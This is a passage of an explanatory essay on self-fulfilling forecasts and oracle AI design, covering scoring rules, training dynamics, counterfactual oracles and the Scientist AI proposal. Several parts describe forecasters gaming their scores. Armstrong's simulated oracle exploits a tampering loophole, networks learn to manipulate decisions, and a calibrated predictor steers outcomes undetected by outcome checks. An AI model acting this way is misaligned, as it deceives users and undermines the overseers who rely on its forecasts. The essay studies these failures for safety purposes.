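Decision theories give different answers in cases like these. Oesterheld and colleagues compare two of them for a single forecast. Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what choosing it would indicate about the outcome, so it recommends the forecast p that maximises S(p, f(p)). Under a form of causal decision theory that Greaves discusses, a person compares credences while holding the current chances fixed, revises, and stops when no other credence looks better, which can happen only at a fixed point. But causal theories don't always give this answer. When Konek and Levinstein evaluate the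 act of adopting a credence by its causal effects, they too find that 0 and 1 are best in Leap and that taking the bribe is best in Imps.

Konek and Levinstein respond by distinguishing a belief from the act of adopting it. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man with a shopping list and a detective who records what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes, and she should correct them rather than swap the goods in his basket. Beliefs are like the detective's notes in that they are good if they fit the world, and changing the world to match them doesn't count in their favor.

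On this view, accepting the bribe would be the best act for someone who cared only about accuracy, but the resulting belief would still be irrational, because Emily would know that other credences fitted the world better than her own. Konek and Levinstein assume here that a person who knows the objective chances will use them to judge accuracy, even if her own credences differ from them. In Promotion, the same assumption implies that Alice would find fault with any credence except 1/2. In Leap, Bob would be satisfied with whatever credence he had, so the theory gives him no way to choose one.

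This seems right about belief, but it doesn't solve the forecaster's problem, because publishing a forecast is an act. A forecaster can announce 0.65 while privately believing 0.6125, which is exactly what the evidence supports after the announcement, and still get the higher score. The example also shows that accuracy and honesty can conflict over a single event, without the eleven children in Emily's case.

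### Many small traders

One remedy is to reduce each forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which every trader submits a probability and the published forecast is a weighted average of them, with larger weights for traders who have more capital. The event responds to the average, but each trader's score depends on their own report. A trader with weight w then has an incentive to misreport that is only w times as strong:

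pₙ − f(m) = w·s·(pₙ − 1/2),

where pₙ is the trader's report, m is the market forecast, and s is the slope of f at m.

Suppose all traders have equal weight in the example with a fixed point of 0.6. A single trader reports 0.65. With two traders, the market forecast is 0.62, with ten it is about 0.603, and with a hundred it is about 0.6003. With many traders, each would still like the event to be more predictable, but has little effect on it and is penalized in full for their own error.

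The result depends on the strong assumptions that everyone knows f, all traders report at once, and their reports form a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues don't prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and they leave open what happens when traders have private information or trade repeatedly. Traders who can coordinate also have the same incentives as a single large trader. If all hundred agree to report 0.65, each earns 0.5225 instead of about 0.52.

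One large trader is enough to spoil the market forecast. The small traders' reports are then more accurate than the market's average, but if everyone looked at those reports instead, the public would be reacting to them, and the model's assumption about what drives the event would no longer hold.

### Forecasters who compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules remove the incentive with as few as two forecasters. They apply when someone has to choose between actions, such as a hospital deciding whether to give extra care. Each forecaster predicts what would happen under each action. The decision maker then chooses an action, and each forecaster receives their own score for that action minus the average score of the others.

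An example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm shows why a single forecaster isn't enough. Action A gives a good result half the time, and action B gives one a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to choose A, and has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69. If the forecaster falsely claims that A works only 20 percent of the time, the decision maker chooses B, and the claim about A is never tested. The forecaster's prediction for B was honest, and B's results are more predictable, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

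Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both that a lone forecaster predicts honestly and that the decision maker takes the action they prefer. One earlier solution was to give every action some chance of being chosen, so that any prediction might be tested, but a hospital could hardly withhold useful treatment at random to improve its forecasters' incentives.

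Now suppose there is also an honest rival, and the decision maker believes the more favourable prediction for each action. If the first forecaster again says that A works 20 percent of the time, the decision maker believes the rival's 50 percent and chooses A. The first forecaster's expected score is then −0.92 and the rival's is −0.69, so the first forecaster has a net loss of 0.22. Exaggerating B's chances to 60 percent would get B chosen, but the prediction would be inaccurate, and the forecaster would have a net loss of about 0.25. Steering the choice towards the more predictable action brings no benefit, because it raises the rival's score by the same amount as the forecaster's.

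Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, and that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that any score that gives no special treatment to any particular outcome, action or forecaster must have this zero-sum form to achieve the result, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

In the intensive-care unit, a single forecaster would do best by claiming that extra care makes death even more likely, since a 90 percent risk is easier to predict than a 20 percent risk. Two competing forecasters would report both risks honestly. The hospital would then treat the patient and could truthfully tell the family that the risk is 20 percent. To do this, the hospital would have to give up its 70 percent rule, which created the loop.

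The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, that they reach an equilibrium, and that the decision maker follows the announced rule for using their predictions. Following it may be hard when the forecasters disagree, because it means ignoring the less favourable prediction. With two forecasters, a decision maker whose preferences meet a standard consistency condition can use the average instead. With three or more, averaging can fail, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh several who understate how good the best action is. Forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody will take.

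The list of actions also has to be detailed. Hudson imagines a diner who asks for predictions about restaurants but not about dishes. The forecaster could still influence what the diner orders, and so how the meal turns out. More detail means more actions to compare, but a search that repeatedly halves the list needs only about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks that could raise their score by influencing the decision learned to do so. They became more accurate about the actions chosen, but after some early progress their accuracy across all actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. The zero-sum score also reduced manipulation in networks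 that had already learned it. Hudson's training used both identical and slightly different pairs of predictions from the same network, so the benefit doesn't seem to require perfect agreement, but nobody has shown that it carries over to forecasters with very different information.

This scheme doesn't fit a bank run well, since no single decision maker controls what depositors do. The same cancellation can still help with an ordinary forecast, at least in the example with a fixed point of 0.6. Suppose two forecasters announce numbers, the public responds to the average, and each forecaster is paid the rival's Brier penalty minus their own. If one says 0.65 and the other says 0.60, the true chance becomes 0.60625. Both expected penalties include the same uncertainty term, which cancels, leaving error terms of about 0.0019 for the forecaster who exaggerated and 0.00004 for the rival. Exaggerating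 now loses money on average, and 0.60 is the best reply to 0.60.

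## Can a forecaster settle on a self-fulfilling answer without looking for one?

The forecasters in the previous section knew how people would react and chose the report with the highest reward. A machine-learning system may have no representation of its own influence, and its designers may not know about fixed points. There are three ways it could still end up reporting one.

- **Explicit search.** The system runs something like bisection or repeated substitution before it answers, because a designer built this in or because training produced it.
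- **Repeated correction.** The system doesn't search, but its developers keep adjusting it to match outcomes that its own forecasts influenced.
- **Trust in a reliable predictor.** The system's model of the world includes a forecaster that is always right, so it discards any story about the future in which that forecaster turns out to be wrong.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a powerful prediction machine. An intern worries that several answers might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose between them. An engineer argues that an answer is the same thing as the observation the machine predicts, so the probability of an event given that the machine predicts it must be one. A mathematician points out that a learning algorithm may never reach a self-fulfilling answer and could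 keep cycling instead. Demski didn't intend any of the characters to be entirely right.

The engineer's argument fails for probability forecasts because announcing a number is a different event from a bank run. At the example bank, the chance of a run given an announcement of 0.5 is 0.476 rather than 0.5.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that there is no reason to expect a predictor to seek fixed points unless someone adds that function. If the training data include facts about the machine, the algorithm looks for patterns in them as in any other data. The resulting world model may contain a device called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing in the model marks that device as the one doing the calculation. Maxwell called such a system a dualist and offered $100 to the first person who could clearly explain how one might go wrong.

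A second argument is that a prediction can't be among the data used to make it, because it doesn't exist yet. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realises before publishing that saying so would make investors sell, which would end the overvaluation. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would still be true once published. A plain predictor doesn't perform this extra check. In the bank example, it would report 0.476, which is right only if nobody publishes it.

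This is a good argument against expecting an explicit search for self-fulfilling answers by default. But Demski replied that a system may give such answers without looking for them. It has to output something in these situations, and whether its outputs converge depends on the learning algorithm and on how people respond.

### Would a simpler model recognise itself?

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought that training would break down the dualism. If the data contain so much information about the predictor that it has to model its own behaviour, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that machinery. A model that uses one set of machinery for both jobs is simpler, and training tends to find simple models.

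Maxwell answered that programs have no special advantage when working on their own code. A file-compression program, for example, isn't unusually good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger replied that the model's simplicity matters, not the data's. In a language model such as GPT-2, training produces nearly all the machinery for making predictions, so a second copy of it would make the model more complex.

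Hubinger seems to be right about where the duplication would occur. Shared machinery would let the predictor guess its own next output with little extra computation, but the predictor would still face the regress of self-simulation and would need a further procedure to make the guess and the answer agree. The argument therefore gives a reason to think that training could produce an explicit search more easily than Maxwell supposed, but not that it would.

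### Which outcomes does the training use?

Lukas Finnveden objected that online training would select models whose forecasts remain true after people have heard them. In online training, the system makes a forecast, people react to it, and the developers then score it against what happened. In offline training, developers collect situations and outcomes beforehand, so no prediction can affect the outcome it is compared with. Maxwell replied that the essay was not about systems trained online, and the two agreed that this explained most of their dispute.

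Developers could switch from one kind of training to the other without noticing. Finnveden pointed out that a team may think it is doing ordinary supervised learning when it asks its system about the future, waits for the results and trains on them. Periodic retraining has the same effect more slowly, because a language model's successors learn partly from text that people wrote after reading its answers.

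### The 1 percent example

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, gave a small model of online learning. In every round the system predicts either A or B. If it predicts B, B happens. If it predicts A, B still happens 1 percent of the time. The system doesn't account for its own influence. It treats B as having a fixed frequency, estimates that frequency from past rounds, and picks its prediction at random, choosing B with that probability. Kosoy thinks random draws are the sensible output for detailed questions, such as what a future president's speech will say, because nobody could list a probability for every possible speech.

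Let b be the share of rounds in which the system predicts B. The share in which B happens is then

b + 0.01(1 − b),

because B follows every prediction of B and one in a hundred predictions of A. This is larger than b unless b is already 1. So the system always sees B slightly more often than it has been predicting it, raises its estimate, and predicts B more often. Kosoy sketches a proof that the system ends up predicting B all the time, as long as its initial beliefs don't rule out any range of frequencies.

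However, this may take far longer than anyone would wait. If the system gives all past rounds equal weight, the share of A predictions shrinks on average only in proportion to n^(−0.01), where n is the number of rounds. Suppose it begins by treating A and B as equally likely, with as much confidence as if it had already seen ten rounds. After a million more rounds, it will still predict A about 45 percent of the time on average. The share falls faster if the system gives recent rounds more weight. If each new outcome gets 1 percent of the weight in the estimate, the share of A predictions halves about every 6,900 rounds.

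The system in this example ends at the most accurate policy, but accuracy isn't what takes it there. Suppose that B follows a prediction of B only 98 percent of the time. The frequencies now match when

b = 0.98b + 0.01(1 − b),

which gives b = 1/3. The system will settle near that value and be right about 98.7 percent of the time, although it could be right 99 percent of the time by always predicting A.

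### What a gradient update leaves out

Most machine-learning systems learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. For a single forecast p with outcome y, the Brier penalty is (p − y)². If y is a constant, the slope of this penalty is 2(p − y), so a small step of size η against the slope changes p to

p + 2η(y − p).

The average value of y is f(p), so the average step is 2η(f(p) − p), which is zero exactly at the fixed points. This is the averaging method from the section on finding an answer, with a weight of 2η. If the steps are small enough for the randomness of single outcomes to cancel out, a forecaster at the example bank will drift to 0.1 if they start below 0.6 and to 0.9 if they start above it.

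But y isn't really a constant, because p influences it. The expected penalty is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), and its full slope is

2(p − f(p)) − 2s(p − 1/2),

where s is the slope of f. An ordinary update uses the first term and leaves out the second, which measures what the forecaster would gain by changing the event. *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, takes its title from a command in machine-learning software that makes a program treat a quantity as constant when it calculates a slope.

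Since the second term is missing, the updates don't favor the fixed point that scores best. The starting value and chance determine which one the system reaches. The updates also don't train a system to give a bad forecast now to make later events easier to predict, because each update corrects the bad forecast without crediting it for what happens afterwards.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes. A forecaster that starts near a fixed point and takes small enough steps will converge to that point if the reaction there is weak enough, meaning that the largest factor by which f can stretch a small change in the forecast is below γ/β. Here γ and β are the least and greatest curvature of the score at the fixed point. For the quadratic score this ratio is 1. For the logarithmic score and a fixed point of 98, 1 and 1 percent, it is about 0.34, so the theorem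 covers fewer reactions.

The proof assumes that the forecaster sees the probabilities f(p). A real system sees only one outcome at a time, so its updates are right on average but noisy. For that case, Oesterheld and colleagues cite a similar result in performative prediction instead of proving their own. They also warn that learning may not converge, and that a system trained this way may pursue some other aim on unfamiliar questions.

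Another of their results doesn't depend on any particular algorithm. They compare the forecaster with a rival who knows f and makes a forecast after hearing the forecaster's, but before the outcome is known. Under mild conditions, the forecaster's average disadvantage against this rival shrinks to zero if and only if the average gap between p and f(p) does too. This is a harder test than the one for the stable mixtures discussed earlier, which only had to match rivals that used a single fixed model. But a forecaster can pass it without settling on one forecast, for example by alternating between 0.1 and 0.9 in the bank example.

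### When training rewards the effect

Some training methods restore the missing term. With policy gradients, a common method in reinforcement learning, the system varies its outputs at random and becomes more likely to repeat those that were followed by high scores. This reinforces a high-scoring forecast whether it scored well by being accurate or by making the event more predictable. Another method, Q-learning, estimates the average score that follows each possible output and chooses the output with the highest estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues note that both methods train the system toward the highest-scoring forecast, which is usually not a fixed point.

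The table applies four kinds of training to the example bank, when the forecaster and the depositors both start from a belief of 0.5.

| Training | Final announcement | True chance of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data only, with no later updates | 0.476 | 0.446 | 0.248 |
| Small steps, with the outcome held fixed | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Small steps, counting the effect on the outcome | 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
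| Comparing the average scores of all announcements | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Only training that holds the outcome fixed leads to a true forecast here. Training that counts the announcement's effect in small steps produces a forecast that is too reassuring by about 5 percentage points. Training that compares all possible announcements produces a forecast of certain disaster, which very nearly comes true. The penalty falls with each row, so a developer who looked only at scores would prefer the last system.

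Developers can also accidentally reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome. Suppose they run an automated search over many learning algorithms and keep the one with the best total score. Each algorithm may use ordinary updates that treat the outcome as fixed, but its total score still includes the effects of its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that the search would therefore favour algorithms that exploit those effects.

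### Four oracles on one curve

Stuart Armstrong compared four of his designs for safer oracles in a simulation. The oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5. The outcome is random, and its mean f(x) and its spread both depend on x. The loss is the squared error, so the expected loss is the squared gap between x and f(x) plus the outcome's variance.

Armstrong's curve has two fixed points. At −2 the slope of f is 2, so repeated correction moves away from it, and the expected loss is 1. At 4 the slope is about −0.83, so repeated correction moves towards it, but outcomes there vary so much that the expected loss is 16. The lowest loss an oracle can get without cheating is 0.25, at −2.5. The outcome there is always −3, so −2.5 is not quite a fixed point, but no randomness adds to the loss. Armstrong also added a loophole at 2.5, where announcing that value tampers with the set-up and brings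 the loss to zero.

| Design | How it chooses an answer | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Announces the average of all outcomes so far | 4 in 69.3% of runs (loss 16), −5 in 30.7% (loss 9) |
| Low bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% (loss 1 for both) |
| High bandwidth | Tries 101 numbers, then keeps the best | 2.5, the loophole (loss 0) |
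| Counterfactual | Predicts what would happen if people saw 0 instead of its answer | 1, the correct mean for that case |

The deluded oracle, a case of repeated correction, never reached the better fixed point. In the runs where it reached the worse one, its loss was higher than it had been early in training. The other runs ended at −5, the lowest forecast allowed. Below −2 the average outcome is lower than the forecast, so forecasts well below −2 tended to keep falling. −5 isn't a fixed point, because the average outcome there is −8. A developer who ran several deluded oracles and kept the one with the lowest loss would have kept one that ended at −5.

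The low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth oracles learned from the effects of their answers. With 11 options, the oracle chose an honest answer about half the time, and only because −2 tied with −3, which is always wrong by 1. With 101 options, it found the loophole, and without the loophole it would have chosen −2.5. The counterfactual oracle, covered in the next section, avoided both problems by answering a question about a world where nobody reads its answer. Armstrong drew the curve to highlight the differences between the designs, so the percentages don't show how often real systems would behave this way.

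### Trust in a reliable predictor

Maxwell came to accept that self-fulfilling forecasts don't always depend on self-awareness, partly because of an argument from a commenter called Bunthut. Suppose the machine's world model contains a single crude fact about "the metal box on your desk", namely that the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's forecast. The machine therefore works out which forecasts would come true, and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. This is the lowest one, since an owner who expects to lose digital records will buy more paper. Because this forecast would come true, it is also the correct answer to the owner's question, so the machine gives it.

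The machine in this example is the box, but it doesn't need to work that out. It also doesn't need to simulate itself in detail, so Maxwell's point about timing doesn't help. The machine's crude belief about the box becomes accurate because the machine acts on it.

A machine is much more likely to come to believe that some predictor is nearly always right than to acquire a belief about paperclips, because a good record would support its trust in the predictor. Suppose the machine forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising it until its parts fit together. If the story includes a forecast by the trusted predictor, that forecast has to match what happens later in the story. Changing the forecast changes how people in the story react, which changes what happens later, and the revisions can stop only when the forecast and the outcome agree. The trusted predictor could be the machine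 itself or a different one, so deleting all information about the machine from its training data wouldn't necessarily help.

Trust of this kind can also favour some answers over others. Suppose a machine assigns a 50 percent chance to another forecaster announcing "run" and 50 percent to "no run". It estimates that "run" would come true 90 percent of the time and "no run" 60 percent of the time. If it then assumes that the forecaster will be right, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for "run" and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "no run", so the probability that the forecaster announces "run" rises to 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent. The assumption shifts the machine's expectations towards the forecast that fulfils itself more reliably, even though nobody has rewarded the machine for predictability.

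All of this requires a machine that revises earlier parts of its story to fit later ones. A machine that works strictly forwards in time, from forecast to reaction to outcome, would infer that the trusted predictor is sometimes wrong. Revision can also get stuck, because a change that removes one mismatch may create another.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a similar process as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses a forecast p to match the world model's probability q, and the other chooses q to match f(p). If they choose simultaneously, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the first part instead anticipates how q will respond to p, it will pick the best-scoring report and exaggerate, as in the previous section. The researchers suggest that the simultaneous version could arise in a system trained only on historical data, if its world model correctly predicts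 how people would respond to its forecasts. Offline training therefore prevents outcomes the system has influenced from affecting its training, but it doesn't rule out self-fulfilling answers.

A machine's operators can also complete the feedback loop by repeatedly asking it the same question. If its data include its previous answer and the public's reaction, each new answer is one step of repeated substitution, and the answers may settle at a fixed point. This can happen even if the machine's parameters are frozen, because the feedback passes through the data. Two machines that receive each other's forecasts could also reach a fixed point this way.

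Demski gives the example of a person who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow its predictions when possible. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, which makes later predictions more confident, and the person settles into a pattern that neither of them chose. A machine good enough to predict this process could give the final pattern as its first answer. The convergence would then happen in the machine's calculation instead of in the person's life, even though nobody had designed the machine to search for such a pattern.

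## Which answer should be given when several would come true?

At the example bank, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each come true. A good forecasting record doesn't show which number a newspaper should print, because one that printed 0.1 about every such bank would be as well calibrated as one that printed 0.9, and would have the same average Brier penalty. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that proper scoring rules do rate some fixed points above others. But the rules give better scores to fixed points closer to 0 or 1 because the outcome is easier to predict there, which isn't a reason to choose a forecast that makes a bank run likely.

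### A calibrated forecaster that explains nothing

Perdomo gives an example of how little calibration can guarantee. The example uses the reaction, from an earlier section, that adds one percentage point to any forecast up to 0.5 and subtracts one from any forecast above it. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin and announces 0.5 after heads or a number very slightly above 0.5 after tails. The event happens 51 percent of the time after the first announcement and about 49 percent of the time after the second, so its overall frequency matches the average forecast. As the two numbers get closer, the forecasts come closer to passing every check with continuous weights.

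Yet nobody could use these forecasts to tell which days the event will happen on. They are always about 0.5, the event happens on half of all days, and the average squared error is 0.25. That equals the variance of the outcomes, so the forecasts explain none of the variation.

Few policies have a larger error than this one. A forecaster who announces 0 every day makes the event happen 1 percent of the time, and one who announces 1 every day makes it happen 99 percent of the time. Either way, the average squared error is 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

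A forecast of 0 every day doesn't explain any variation in the outcome. Its error is small because the forecast itself has removed nearly all the variation there was to explain. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have equal errors, so a forecaster needs some criterion other than accuracy to choose between making the event almost never happen and making it almost always happen.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

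One way to avoid this choice is to ask a question that has only one answer. The counterfactual oracle, one of the four designs in Stuart Armstrong's simulation, predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019), the oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes a device erases the prediction before anyone sees it and adds an erasure message to the oracle's record. The oracle always gives the best prediction for the case where erasure happens, even when people are about to read the prediction.

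Rubi and Johannes, two AI safety researchers, explain how developers could train such a system. They would hide a small random share of its answers until the outcome was known, and update the system only on those answers. If a hidden answer doesn't leak, it can't affect the event, so an honest probability gets the best expected score. Training doesn't reward the system for influencing the event, because answers that could do so are never scored.

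At the bank, depositors who read no forecast expect a run with probability 0.5, and the true chance is 0.476. The counterfactual oracle therefore reports 0.476. This is its only correct answer, and finding it doesn't require solving f(p) = p.

The training is slow and wasteful. If developers erase one answer in a hundred, they get only one training example per hundred questions, and each one means withholding an answer somebody wanted. Training on records from before the oracle existed would be more efficient, but Rubi and Johannes point out that it could produce different predictions. Even on a morning when the forecast is erased, the newspaper's readers live in a world where they usually get one, and the oracle's earlier answers have already affected that world.

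### A world the reader is never in

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody reads it, but reading it makes that assumption false, as the reader knew when asking. If the newspaper prints 0.476 and depositors take it as a forecast of what will happen, the chance of a run falls to 0.446.

This objection is strong if the reader wants to know what will happen, but much weaker if the reader is deciding whether to intervene. In Hudson's intensive-care unit, a counterfactual oracle would report a 90 percent risk of death for the patient who gets extra care only if a forecast prompts it. The doctors then give the care and the risk falls to 20 percent, but 90 percent is still the correct risk for what would have happened without the forecast. No single forecast would be self-consistent for this patient.

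Armstrong also suggests comparing the counterfactual answer with the oracle's ordinary prediction to measure how much that prediction would change events. In the bank example, printing 0.1 would lower the chance of a run from 0.476 by about 38 percentage points, and printing 0.9 would raise it by about 42. A newspaper could publish this comparison with its forecast, or an editor could use it to decide which forecasts to recheck.

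### When the erased world isn't clean

Erasure works only if the erased answer doesn't reach the public some other way. Rubi and Johannes expect that people who don't get an answer will ask again, perhaps in different words, and that some of the repeated answers will reach them. The training data for the topic will then come from a world that the oracle has influenced.

In the bank example, suppose the newspaper asks the oracle every morning, and on an erased morning depositors keep believing the last forecast they read. The correct counterfactual answer is then f of that earlier forecast. If depositors start at 0.5 and read each new answer, the oracle performs repeated substitution, one step a day, and its answers will settle at 0.1.

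A second oracle causes similar trouble even if nobody repeats a question. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and depositors who can't read one newspaper believe the other. If the oracles answer a and b, then a must equal f(b) and b must equal f(a). At the bank, the only solutions are for both to report 0.1, both 0.6 or both 0.9. These are the original fixed points, so the choice between them remains even though each oracle ignores its own influence.

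Rubi and Johannes state that only fixed points can be in equilibrium in such a system, which is true at the bank but not for every self-defeating reaction. On the congested road from an earlier section, one oracle could report a 98 percent chance of congestion and the other 2 percent. If the first report is erased, drivers believe the 2 percent and fill the road, and if the second is erased, they believe the 98 percent and stay away. Each oracle is right about what happens when its own report is erased, so neither has reason to change its answer.

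If the newspapers erased their forecasts on the same randomly chosen mornings, neither oracle would learn from the other's effects. But the competing newspapers would have to coordinate, and readers would get no forecast from either one on those mornings.

Another option is to ask the oracle about a world where it doesn't exist. But people there would still want a forecast, so they might build another oracle, and the prediction would have to account for that oracle's answer. Ruling out every oracle avoids this, but the resulting world may differ a great deal from ours. Rubi and Johannes also know of no way to train an oracle to make such predictions, since developers can't randomly move some of their questions to a world without oracles.

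One proposal is for the oracle to predict what would happen in an imagined world where people read a fixed set of probabilities from a simpler system instead of the oracle's answer. In the bank example, if the simpler system gives 0.5, the oracle reports f(0.5), or 0.476. If it gives 0.7, the oracle reports 0.718. The answer is unique only because someone has already chosen the number that people in the imagined world read.

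### Choosing the answer with the best consequences

A forecaster could instead accept that several answers are correct and pick the one that leads to the best outcome. Abram Demski, who wrote the Predict-O-Matic story, described a general theory of this kind in 2023 under the name FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory. Most decision theories start with a list of possible actions. In FixDT an agent starts with only a function b, which takes any set of probabilities p the agent might believe and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if it did. The agent then chooses its beliefs by two rules:

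1. The beliefs must satisfy b(p) = p, so that holding them doesn't make them false.
2. Among the beliefs that pass the first rule, the agent adopts those with the highest expected value.

Choosing an action is a special case of choosing between fixed points. Suppose a robot's motor runs if the robot's probability that it will run is above 1/2, and otherwise stays off. A probability of 1 makes the motor run and a probability of 0 keeps it off, so both are fixed points. If running the motor better serves the robot's goals, the robot adopts the belief that the motor will run, and this makes the motor run without a separate step for selecting an action.

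FixDT also gives a definite answer for Bob's leap across the chasm, where every credence is a fixed point. Bob believes he is certain to succeed, because he would rather survive. But preferences only decide among fixed points. Alice's chance of promotion is one minus her confidence, so she has to believe 1/2 however much she wants the job. And Emily can't deny that she sees a child, even to be right about ten others, because that denial isn't a fixed point.

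Demski applies the theory to a news network whose reports can start or prevent bank runs. The network reports as accurately as it can, and when several reports would be accurate, it picks the one that would lead to the fewest runs. For the example bank, it would report 0.1.

The network has to know the curve to do this, and its own accuracy can stop it from learning the curve. Suppose the network is nearly certain that these banks have a 90 percent chance of a run whatever it reports. It reports 0.9, and 90 percent of them have runs. In fact, a report of 0.1 would also have come true. But the true theory and the network's theory predict the same result after a report of 0.9, so the network can't tell from the results which is right. It could find out by reporting 0.1, but it believes that report would be false, so the first rule forbids making it.

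An agent that judges theories by outcomes can learn about dynamically stable fixed points much more easily than unstable ones. If the network reports 0.12, near the stable fixed point at 0.1, about 10.9 percent of the banks have runs, which supports any theory that was lowering the forecast towards 0.1. Near the unstable fixed point at 0.6, the outcomes support theories that move the forecast away from it. Demski notes that the stable fixed points may be terrible and the unstable ones wonderful.

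Demski considers a network in that position. Runs keep exceeding its forecasts by about 5 percent, so each revision that makes the forecasts more accurate also makes runs more likely. Its executives could ask reporters to cut each forecast by 10 percent to make runs less likely. But the published figures would then no longer be probabilities in the ordinary sense, and viewers who noticed the policy could add the 10 percent back.

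Having preferences about the outcome is a serious complication for a forecaster, although it is central to being an agent. Rubi and Johannes argue that an oracle that picks whichever answer is better for humanity needs a correct account of what is better. Building a system that only answers questions was supposed to avoid that problem.

### Separating the predictor from the chooser

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which gives the two jobs to different parts of a system. The Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset, and the Scaffold, which is program code, decides what to release.

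The Predictor treats a released answer as an intervention, a value the Scaffold sets from outside. For any number q, the Scaffold can query the Predictor for the chance of a bank run if q is released, and a Predictor that has learned the bank's curve returns f(q). This is ordinary evaluation, with one correct result for each q. Outcomes that follow a released answer never feed back into the same training run. Developers may add them to the data for a later run, but only as records of what happened, so training doesn't reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

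The Scaffold handles the self-reference by looking for a number q that equals the Predictor's estimate of the event's probability given that the Scaffold releases q. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold picks one using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

A further check, the Guardrail, compares the predicted log-odds of harm if the Scaffold releases the answer with the log-odds if it stays silent. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). In the bank example, where the harm is a run, the log-odds are about −0.1 if the Scaffold stays silent. Releasing a forecast of 0.1 lowers them to −2.2, releasing 0.6 raises them to 0.4, and releasing 0.9 raises them to 2.2. A Guardrail that blocked any answer that raised the log-odds by 0.25 or more above their value under silence would allow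 only the forecast of 0.1.

If no number qualifies, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest. This fallback would be dangerous in Hudson's intensive-care unit. The closest forecast there is 70 percent, which also scores best, but it leaves patients without the extra care that would save most of them. The Guardrail wouldn't block it, because giving no forecast would also leave those patients without the extra care. The people who write the Scaffold would have to anticipate this and give a criterion based on harm priority over closeness.

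### The power in choosing

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much a forecaster can influence the outcome by choosing among correct forecasts. A number moves one step left or right at each turn. If the forecaster announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the actual probability, so every forecast in that range is correct.

Suppose a forecaster wants the number to reach 100. It announces 3/4 when the number is below 100, 1/4 when it is above, and 1/2 when it is at 100. The number drifts towards 100 by an average of half a step per turn, and once there it stays within two steps of 100 more than 90 percent of the time. All the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so checking them only against outcomes would reveal no fault.

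Bengio and colleagues propose a symmetry condition to prevent a Predictor from doing this. If nothing in the data or the starting assumptions distinguishes a future from its mirror image, the Predictor must treat the two alike, so any pull towards 100 must come with an equal pull towards −100. This rules out holding the number at 100 but, as they acknowledge, not at 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition also applies to the Predictor, while in their design the Scaffold chooses among fixed points, and the audit is the only protection against steering by the Scaffold.

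An audit can confirm that the code follows its rule, but people still have to agree on the rule. Preferring the forecast with the fewest runs is easy to defend at a sound bank. A neutral rule is much harder to find for an election in which publishing one forecast would lead to one candidate's win and publishing another would lead to the rival's. The Predictor's errors can also change the choice. If the Predictor placed the bank's whole curve just over 5.4 percentage points too high, the only forecast left for the Scaffold to choose would be a certain run.

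### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult forecasters to learn something and act on it. He proposes that the oracle report a credal set, meaning a set of probabilities, instead of one number, so that it has nothing to choose.

Philosophers have defended such answers on other grounds. Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued in 1985 that someone may decline to give a definite probability because they see clearly that any exact number would be arbitrary given the evidence. Levi was concerned with evidence that doesn't justify a number. At the bank, the forecaster may have complete evidence, but even knowing the entire curve gives them no factual grounds for printing 0.1 instead of 0.9.

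We now need to know how people react when the oracle answers with a set of numbers. Let f(C) be the chance of the event if that set is C. If C contains a single number p, f(C) is the familiar f(p). If C is empty, the oracle has declined to answer, and we call f(C) the baseline.

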